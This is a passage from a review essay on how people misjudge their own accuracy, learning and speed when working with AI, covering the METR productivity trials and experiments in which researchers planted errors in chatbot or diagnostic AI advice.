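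It would be useful to know whether people who checked their own answers judged themselves more accurately. Fernandes and colleagues see no clear differences between the groups, but the group average scores they list imply an overall average of 12.5. The actual overall average was 12.98, so at least one of the group averages must be wrong.

### Confidence on other tasks

Cognitive offloading means handing over part of one's mental work to a tool. Its effect on confidence seems to depend on which part people hand over. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help for their memory and their judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked without help. Help with judgement alone made people overconfident, while help with both memory and judgement made them underconfident.

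Here AI help made calibration worse, which conflicts with the equal errors in Study 2 of Fernandes and colleagues. The underconfidence also conflicts with the common assumption that AI help always makes people overrate their work. It could arise if help with both parts of the task improved people's decisions more than they realised, or if they felt less sure of decisions to which they had contributed little.

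In a third kind of task, everyday planning, help from AI made people more confident in themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) asked people to list the steps for organising four events, such as a dinner party and a staff retreat. In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see a chatbot's advice. Those who chose to see it had started with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI than those who declined. Comparing the two groups would therefore have confused the effect of the advice with these initial differences.

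The second experiment avoided this by randomly choosing which of its 300 participants received advice. Advice increased people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. Some of that increase may have been justified, because people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans. But the researchers had removed an important step from every piece of advice, and people who relied on it tended not to notice, which made their plans worse in that respect.

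Other research suggests that AI can also improve calibration. *Knowing (not) to know* describes two experiments in which experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Some of them first saw explanations of how the AI reached its predictions, and this improved the match between their confidence and their accuracy. The result shows that the design of the help matters, and that using AI doesn't always make confidence less accurate. However, the groups with and without explanations both had access to the AI, so the comparison can't show whether either would have judged itself better without it.

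People may also lose track of what they contributed, which would make it hard to judge what the finished work shows about their ability. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which people later tried to recall which ideas, and which elaborations of those ideas, they had produced with AI. When people had worked without AI, their confidence was a good guide to whether they remembered the source of an idea correctly. It was a weaker guide when they had used AI throughout, and almost useless when they had used it only for the ideas or only for the elaborations. For the source of elaborations, confidence was most informative when people had used AI throughout.

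### Feeling that one has learned

Students who use AI to study have to judge how well they will manage later without it. Eleftheriou and colleagues found that students often get this wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that students in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues did not recognise that their performance had declined after they practised with a standard chatbot.

Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning* describes an experiment at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea in which researchers randomly assigned 88 students to use GPT-4o at different stages of studying. Students who used it while solving problems did better on a later test than those who used it while reading about new concepts. But within the first group, those who usually relied heavily on AI tended to score lower, even though heavy users felt they had learned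 more and were more satisfied.

The press release has "High Dependency Lowers Actual Test Scores" in its title, but the researchers did not assign students to be dependent on AI. Weaker students may rely on AI more because they find the work harder, and they might overestimate their learning even without it, as the original double curse predicts. The researchers did randomize when students used AI, and using it to solve problems was better than using it to read.

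People's feelings about their learning sometimes match how much they learned. In a review of offloading, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe research comparing people who learned about a topic from an AI's summaries with people who used Google. The AI users spent less time, learned less and felt less ownership of what they had learned. Their weaker sense of ownership was consistent with their having learned less, though they may not have known how much they had missed. Feeling ownership isn't the same as predicting a test score, so this result is only loosely comparable with the others.

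### Time people think they save

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, correcting a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. One group of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take. A second group of about 1,000, which included some people from the first, did them either alone or with GPT-4o.

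| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People knew roughly how long they would take by themselves, but thought AI would be twice as fast as it was. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average. On the easier half of the tasks, people with AI took ten seconds longer than people without it. They found the work less effortful, but the difference was smaller than people had predicted.

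The illusion was partly specific to AI. When people imagined working with a highly intelligent person, they expected to save only about 11 seconds. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), which reports a related experiment with 1,237 people, also found that people expected too much of AI but not of another person.

Experience didn't correct the error. In another experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 45% of the next ones, while people who had worked alone chose it for 28%. Those who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Because Yu and colleagues mostly compared one group's average predictions with another group's average times, they can't say how wrong any particular person was. Their participants also had to use a chat window even for trivial sums, and AI's advantage would presumably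 be greater on longer tasks.

In the best-known experiment on longer tasks, however, experts made a larger mistake. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

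Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. The programmers predicted it would take 76 minutes with AI, and after the study they believed it had taken 80. It actually took 119. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

The programmers had recorded how long each task took, so they had the information they needed to notice the slowdown. But no programmer did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to imagine how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. Each programmer did only about 15 tasks, of very different sizes, so the pattern would have been hard to see in their own records.

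The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part before were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the new participants were an estimated 4% faster. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the real gains are larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

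In an analysis of transcripts from January 2026, METR (2026) also estimated that seven of its staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast when they gave them to a coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks largely by itself. METR treats this as an upper limit on the true benefit because people choose tasks that suit the tool.

In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The typical claim about the value of their work was smaller, an increase of between 1.4 and 2 times. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among the 16 programmers it studied. The two results cover different people and different quantities, but they are a reason to treat such claims with caution. Seven respondents claimed on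 at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine the public output of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

### What it means when experts are wrong

If experts misjudge their own work with AI, a lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation. The programmers in METR's trial knew their projects extremely well. Nearly everybody in the experiments by Yu and colleagues could add two numbers, and they accurately predicted how long they would take without AI. But both groups misjudged the difference that AI made.

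A defender of the double curse could reply that these people were experts in programming or addition but novices at judging how AI affects working time. This is fair, but almost everyone is a novice at that, because almost nobody sees how the same task would have gone without AI. The double curse would then lose its main prediction, that experts judge their own performance more accurately than beginners do.

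Misjudging time is also different from missing errors. The projects in METR's trial had strict standards, and the code that passed review rarely contained mistakes. The programmers' expertise may have helped them reject bad AI suggestions even as they misjudged how long this took. If so, the detection claim could be true even though experts are as bad as anyone at estimating how much AI helps them.

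People at every level of skill may make the same mistake partly because AI makes the work feel easier. In the study of the speedup illusion, people with AI took as long as people without it but found the work easier. If people judge speed partly by effort, easier work will seem faster. High expectations of AI may also contribute. Participants in Study 1 of Fernandes and colleagues expected ChatGPT to get most of the questions right, and nobody told them during the task whether its answers were correct.

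Knowing about the bias may improve self-assessment more than knowing the subject does. In METR's survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group studied. They may have been more accurate because they knew from the 2025 trial how wrong other skilled people had been. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI is less good at.

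## Experiments in which the AI answer is wrong by design

If a chatbot answers 19 out of 20 questions correctly, a user who accepts every answer will score almost the same as one who checks each answer carefully, so it is hard to tell from their scores which of them was checking. Accepting every answer may also be sensible when the AI is this accurate.

Planting errors is the easiest way for researchers to get enough of them to test whether people notice. It also allows a fairer comparison between right and wrong answers. A chatbot's own errors fall mostly on hard questions, which users might well get wrong anyway. If researchers choose at random which answers will be wrong, people see right and wrong answers to the same questions. The drawback is that participants meet far more errors than they would in ordinary use, and researchers don't tell them how many to expect. Some of those who accept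 a planted error are therefore relying on a habit of trust that serves them well outside the experiment.

### Puzzles with a sabotaged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers in three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person tried seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, where the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. Most participants also had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

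In Study 1, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory, a third of them without the chatbot. Those working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. A chatbot that was right therefore added 25 percentage points, and one that was wrong took away 14. (Shaw and Nave's abstract puts the loss at 15.)

These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people opened it, they gave the chatbot's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

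Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one sum but stays in charge of the reasoning. But the researchers did not observe how closely people scrutinized the answers. They counted it as surrender whenever someone opened the chat and then gave its wrong answer, even if that person had thought hard about it and found it convincing.

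The figure of 80% also exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because the planted error was the answer that people tend to think of by themselves. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave this answer. The drop in right answers is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. When people opened the chat and it was wrong, at most 20% of their final answers could have been right, compared with 46% for people working alone. The wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by at least 26 percentage points, if the people who opened the chat were otherwise just as good at the puzzles. They may have been worse, since people who are stuck have more reason to ask.

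Rejecting wrong answers is a sign of error detection only if people reject right answers less often. In the table, a rejection means that someone opened the chat and then gave a different answer.

| | Puzzles right without AI | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 20% | 7% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 47% | 25% | 20% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 28% | 33% |
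| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64% | 42% | 8% |

In Study 1, people were nearly three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. In the two later studies, this gap was much smaller among people without a time limit or a bonus, and in Study 3 it was small enough to be due to chance. This may be partly because most of the later participants took part online.

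Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but not clearly more gullible. They accepted 72% of the wrong answers with 30 seconds per puzzle, compared with 75% with no time limit. They also rejected a third of the right answers when rushed, though some of these "rejections" may come from people who ran out of time. Under time pressure, those who used the chat at least twice got 71% of their answers correct when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

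### Confidence and resistance

In Study 1, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 0–100 scale, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their average score rose much less, from 46% to about 51%. If we read the ratings as percentages, people with the chatbot were overconfident by about 26 points and people without it by about 20.

The sabotage probably accounts for this result, so it is weak evidence that AI help makes people overrate themselves, a claim that Fernandes and colleagues' experiment with a control group did not support. People's confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot, so it would probably have been much the same if the chatbot had always been right. They would then have scored about 71%, close to their confidence of 77.

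In Study 3, people rated each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right.

In Study 1, people who said they trusted AI opened the chat more often and accepted more of its wrong answers. Those who did better on a two-minute test of reasoning ability accepted fewer. Across all three studies, planted errors also harmed people less if they had a high "need for cognition", or enjoyment of effortful thinking. In Study 2, however, only trust predicted who followed the chatbot.

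The double curse predicts the link with reasoning ability, because people who can solve such puzzles should also be better at spotting wrong solutions. The link could also arise because good reasoners are more willing to think a puzzle through. Shaw and Nave measured general ability, and in the later studies each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, too few to show who could have solved the rest.

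Some people avoided the planted errors by not asking the AI. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat at most once and scored about as well as people do without AI.

### Money and feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave offered about half of 450 people 20 cents and entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about twice as many as the other group, but still accepted most of them. It also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's right answers.

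Study 3 gave the same people both a bonus and feedback, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. A bonus gives people a reason to check the chatbot's answers, while feedback can show them that the chatbot makes mistakes.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without a bonus. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. In the early experiments they got about half of them right, no better than chance. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all of them. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had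 answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average).

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who gave up their right answer, with feedback | Students who gave up their right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Four wrong answers in a row did not make students detectably more careful when they got no feedback, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Students did learn to discount an adviser that was always wrong when they got feedback.

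But feedback also made students more vulnerable. After learning that the adviser had been right four times in a row, two-thirds of them let it persuade them to abandon an answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned how far to trust the source, which Goldman recommends to novices, but not how to find a flaw in its argument.

In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, the chatbot was right or wrong at random. People who merely trusted it less would have rejected more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. The group given a bonus and feedback rejected fewer right answers, so a change in trust cannot explain the result, and they were probably judging the answers one by one.

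In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students' trust in their adviser was high from the first conversation, even though the instructions had warned that the adviser might not always be correct. It fell only when feedback revealed mistakes. The researchers had expected students to start out wary and to gain trust in an adviser with a good record. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, people ended up agreeing with an AI adviser in 83% of conversations and with a human one in 65%. These advisers were trying to persuade, and the AI could invent facts to support a false answer, so the test was harsher than an ordinary chat in which the AI makes an unintentional mistake.

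### Questions about film details

Jones and colleagues gave students two options, neither of which was "I don't know". Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people wanted to suspend judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made this their main question in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. They could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model is likely to invent an answer to such questions. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. In Study 1a, participants could ask the model the questions.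 In the later studies, they saw one of three answers it had given earlier.

In the last three rows of the table, "money" means that people won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while suspending judgement cost nothing.

| | Suspended judgement, without AI | Suspended judgement, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
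| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people almost stopped saying that they didn't know. In Study 2 without money, they answered more questions than people without AI but got far fewer right, and their average confidence was 75.9 instead of 29.6. (Suspended judgement was unusually rare in this study even without AI, perhaps because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.)

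The AI's answers filled gaps and also replaced answers that would have been right. For example, Asenath's pet is a cat, which is an easy guess for a story set in Egypt, but the prepared AI answers were a monkey, a falcon and a dove. Some of the few right answers in the AI group may also have been copied. One of the prepared answers to a question about a turtle's colour was green, which the researchers accepted as right, so someone who copied everything would have got about 6% right on average.

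In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically with each question. People suspended judgement on 1% of questions when no money was involved and 7% when it was, almost the same as when they had to ask for advice. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to consult an AI. This is relevant to search engines that place an AI summary above the results.

Money made people somewhat more careful. With money at stake in Study 2, they asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got 17% right instead of 10%. Money hardly increased how often people suspended judgement until Study 3, when the researchers reminded them of the payment rule with every question. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on suspended judgement, but found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

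Under this payment rule, writing "I don't know" loses nothing, and a guess is worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The averages for Study 2 imply that people without AI lost about 7 cents over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 38 cents.

### Was it unreasonable to believe the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a model that failed on their questions. They also tried three models that were stronger at the time, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on one question about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* but got most of the others right. The experiments therefore can't show how often a good chatbot would mislead people about films, and the researchers did not intend them to.

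Participants could sensibly have relied on the AI, because nobody had told them it was unreliable. The paper argues that they couldn't have, since the advice was usually wrong. But whether it is sensible to rely on a source depends on what one has reason to believe about it, and someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia has some reason to believe the next answer. A film encyclopaedia full of misprints would probably also have made people stop saying "I don't know". Even an average confidence of 76 is about right for someone who thinks the AI answers three out of four such questions correctly.

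To show that AI lowers people's standards for answering, researchers would have to compare it with another source that people trust equally, or tell people how often the AI is wrong and see whether they still follow it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested what happens when the AI's advice is usually right.

The same objection applies to Shaw and Nave's puzzles. An unaltered chatbot would solve most of them, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be the best policy. But the objection is weaker here because participants could often have tested the answer themselves, whatever they thought of its source.

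### Failing to check and being unable to check

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have had doubts but not checked, or may have checked and missed the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with wrong AI answers and distinguished scepticism, verification and reliance. All 18 studies they classified examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether people checked its answers, and only two examined whether people doubted them. Researchers therefore usually know that people accepted a wrong answer but have to infer why.

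Shaw and Nave used reworded versions of well-known puzzles, and *Cognitive Reflection Test* lists some of the originals. In one of them, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The correct answer is 47 days, and the tempting wrong answer is 24. If the lily pads covered half the lake on day 24, they would cover all of it on day 25, so anyone who rereads the puzzle and doubles a half can see that 24 is wrong without working out the right answer. Someone who accepts 24 from a chatbot probably hasn't checked it, and her mistake is poor evidence that she was unable to check it.

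Errors that are easy to expose are also hard for an AI to defend. One of Jones and colleagues' questions was a version of this puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. When they instructed the AI to argue for the wrong answer to this question, it gave up in 54% of conversations, whereas on 11 of the 30 questions it never did.

Some puzzles are harder to check. Another of the originals states that five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is five, because each machine makes one widget every five minutes. People need that same insight to reject the wrong answer and to find the right one, as the double curse assumes.

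People may also get a puzzle wrong after thinking about it. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, concluded from response times that unwillingness to think plays only a limited role in poor scores on the original three puzzles.

When Shaw and Nave gave people a bonus and feedback, the share of the chatbot's wrong answers they accepted fell from 80% to 58%, even though nobody taught them how to solve the puzzles. This is the best evidence that people could have rejected roughly a quarter of the errors they normally accepted if they had tried harder or been more suspicious. The remaining errors might reflect a lack of ability or a bonus that was too small.

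Most people could not work out the answers to the film questions by reasoning. Someone who has never seen *Joseph: King of Dreams* can't tell from the question whether Asenath has a monkey. She could look it up, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone did. If she doesn't, the safest response is to suspend judgement. She can do that without knowing the film, as long as she notices that the AI's answer is her only evidence and doubts that it is enough.

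People who had seen the films might have noticed more. One prepared answer about Agatha's hairstyle mentions a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck. In the film, her birthmark is on her face and shaped like Mexico, so a viewer who remembered it would have had good reason to doubt the rest of the answer. The double curse predicts this kind of difference, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare people who had seen the films with people who had not. Shaw and Nave did not vary what people knew about the puzzles, so neither set of experiments tests the double curse directly.

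### Being sure and being right

Jones and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They combined the conversations in which the AI disagreed with someone, across all four experiments, and estimated how often that person came to agree with the AI, depending on how sure the person had been beforehand.

| | AI won over people who were 50% confident | AI won over people who were 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
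| Person was right, AI argued for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Person was wrong, AI argued for the right answer | 83% | 77% |

Unsure people deferred to the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong, as the detection claim predicts for novices. Confidence made people less likely to defer mainly when their own answer was right. If confidence had only made them stubborn, those who were confidently wrong would have resisted just as much. People who were right may have known something that let them spot the flaw in a false argument.

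This is only indirect evidence about knowledge. Jones and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and they did not control who was right or confident. With two options and average scores close to 50%, many of the right answers must have been lucky guesses.

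## Experiments comparing novices and experts on the same AI output

If the double curse holds, people who know more about a subject should catch more of an AI's mistakes in it. Researchers can test this by showing the same AI output to people with different amounts of training. Most of these experiments are in medicine, where years of practice are a rough measure of knowledge and later tests often settle which diagnosis was right.

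### Scans with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious it looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

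| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups rejected correct suggestions about equally often, on 18% to 20% of mammograms. If the very experienced radiologists had simply been more suspicious of the AI, they would have rejected more of its correct suggestions too. They were better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, as the double curse predicts, but they still chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

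The inexperienced radiologists rejected 20% of the right suggestions and chose the right category for 20% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. They probably rejected more than 20% of the wrong suggestions, because someone who rejects a wrong suggestion may then choose another wrong category. The equal percentages therefore don't show that they couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones at all.

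*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine people looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on brain scans. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Each experience group made 30 readings of these scans without AI and 30 with it. The inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

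Without AI, the inexperienced readers had done as well on these scans as the very experienced ones, but they may have been right because they missed harmless features. A reader who overlooks a harmless widening of an artery will correctly call the scan unremarkable. Once the AI flags the widening, she needs to know how it differs from an aneurysm. Checking the AI's answer may take more knowledge here than reaching the right answer alone.

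Knowledge helps less when the AI misses something, because nothing draws the reader's attention to it. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but when the AI had wrongly cleared the mammogram, they found only 39% and looked less at the cancers. At least some of these misses probably came from not looking, since they found most cancers without a misleading suggestion.

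### The public, medical students and doctors

The largest comparison is by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. After a short lesson on the warning signs, each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's verdict. The AI was always right about ten of them and wrong about two.

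Some people saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar photographs, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's diagnosis to explain, so when that diagnosis was wrong, the explanation still supported it.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
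|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They produced the largest overall gain because the AI was usually right. With these figures, written explanations would do better than a verdict alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

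One of the researchers told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps. This is true in percentage points, but people got about 70% of the photographs right without AI, so right advice could correct at most 30 answers in a hundred, while wrong advice could spoil up to 70. Relative to those limits, right advice had the larger effect. With written explanations, it corrected a net 45% of the answers it could have corrected, while wrong advice spoiled a net 30% of those it could have spoiled. With only a verdict, the shares were 29% and 21%.

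These members of the public were therefore somewhat better than chance at telling when to follow the AI. This calculation assumes that, without help, they were as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on those it got right, and the AI may well have made its mistakes on harder photographs. But the conclusion would reverse only if people's unaided accuracy on the photographs the AI got wrong was below about 40%. The participants had also just received a lesson on melanoma, so they knew more than most people who photograph a mole and ask a chatbot about it.

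Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 33% with it. Wrong AI suggestions hardly changed their accuracy, and the researchers conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors.

The doctors' low starting accuracy makes this conclusion doubtful. They got so few diagnoses right on their own that their accuracy could not fall much when the AI was wrong. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed its error, but her accuracy doesn't change. The researchers would need to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whether or not their own first diagnosis was right.

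The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants who answered correctly only when the AI was right "deferential". The share of deferential students was 6.7 percentage points higher than the share of deferential doctors, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 13 points. But this measure partly counts a lack of skill as deference. A doctor who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of the photographs right would still have about a three-in-four chance of answering incorrectly on every photograph that came with a wrong suggestion.

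Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that resilience to wrong advice "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". That claim is too strong for a small difference on such a measure. The public's results have a milder version of the same problem. Deferential members of the public had scored 65.8% without AI, compared with 72.5% for the others, but a more skilled person is also more likely to get at least one of the AI's two errors right on her own.

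Written explanations also affected doctors' and the public's confidence differently. Among doctors who saw them, confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, compared with 0.08 among doctors without AI. Among the public, the explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. The doctors may have compared the explanations with what they knew about the disease, as the researchers suggest, while the public had little to compare them with. However, the two groups did different tasks, and GPT-4V wrote separate explanations for each.

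### How much doctors still miss

Trials with faulty advice from language models show that doctors often accept errors in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

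Doctors with unaltered advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with faulty advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered accuracy on those cases by about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably lowered accuracy more among those who read them. The trial had no group without AI training, so it can't show whether the course helped.

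How an AI presents a wrong answer can greatly change how often the same kind of expert follows it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with a language model's help. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 25% to 31% of cases if it gave its standard answer, and followed its first choice in 63% to 80% if it gave a list of possible diagnoses. The list may have made the model look thorough instead of prompting physicians to consider the alternatives.

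Some doctors follow an AI's wrong answer even when they know the right one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which trainee radiologists classified breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they often still classified the image correctly. But in 19.4% of these cases they changed their recommendation to fit the AI's estimate. The double curse can't explain these mistakes, because the trainees' own classification conflicted with the AI's estimate.

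How much harm this does depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Twelve readings, or 10% of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all readings, met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

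In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, medical experts made 560 judgements about whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They changed 67 of these to agree with the AI, 29 for the better and 38 for the worse. Harmful changes affected about 7% of all judgements, roughly 30 times the share in the lung trial, although both studies tested specialists.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

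An expert may reject more wrong answers than a novice simply because she trusts AI less, so researchers also need to count the right answers she rejects.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues showed 22 endoscopists videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. The endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera, had to spot the early signs of cancer. The AI system, Verit-AI, was right in 85% of the decisions the researchers tabulated.

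In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors then saw answers from an AI system based on the language model Llama 4, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI got about 86% of such questions right.

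| | Had the right answer but ended up wrong after wrong AI advice | Had the wrong answer and ended up wrong despite right AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert endoscopists | 15 of 52 (29%) | 113 of 183 (62%) |
| Expert endoscopists | 5 of 18 (28%) | 41 of 57 (72%) |
| Dermatology doctors, all cases | 17 of 48 (35%) | 61 of 171 (36%) |
| Dermatology doctors who thought a cited passage supported the AI | 15 of 23 (65%) | 28 of 121 (23%) |
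| Dermatology doctors who thought none did | 2 of 25 (8%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

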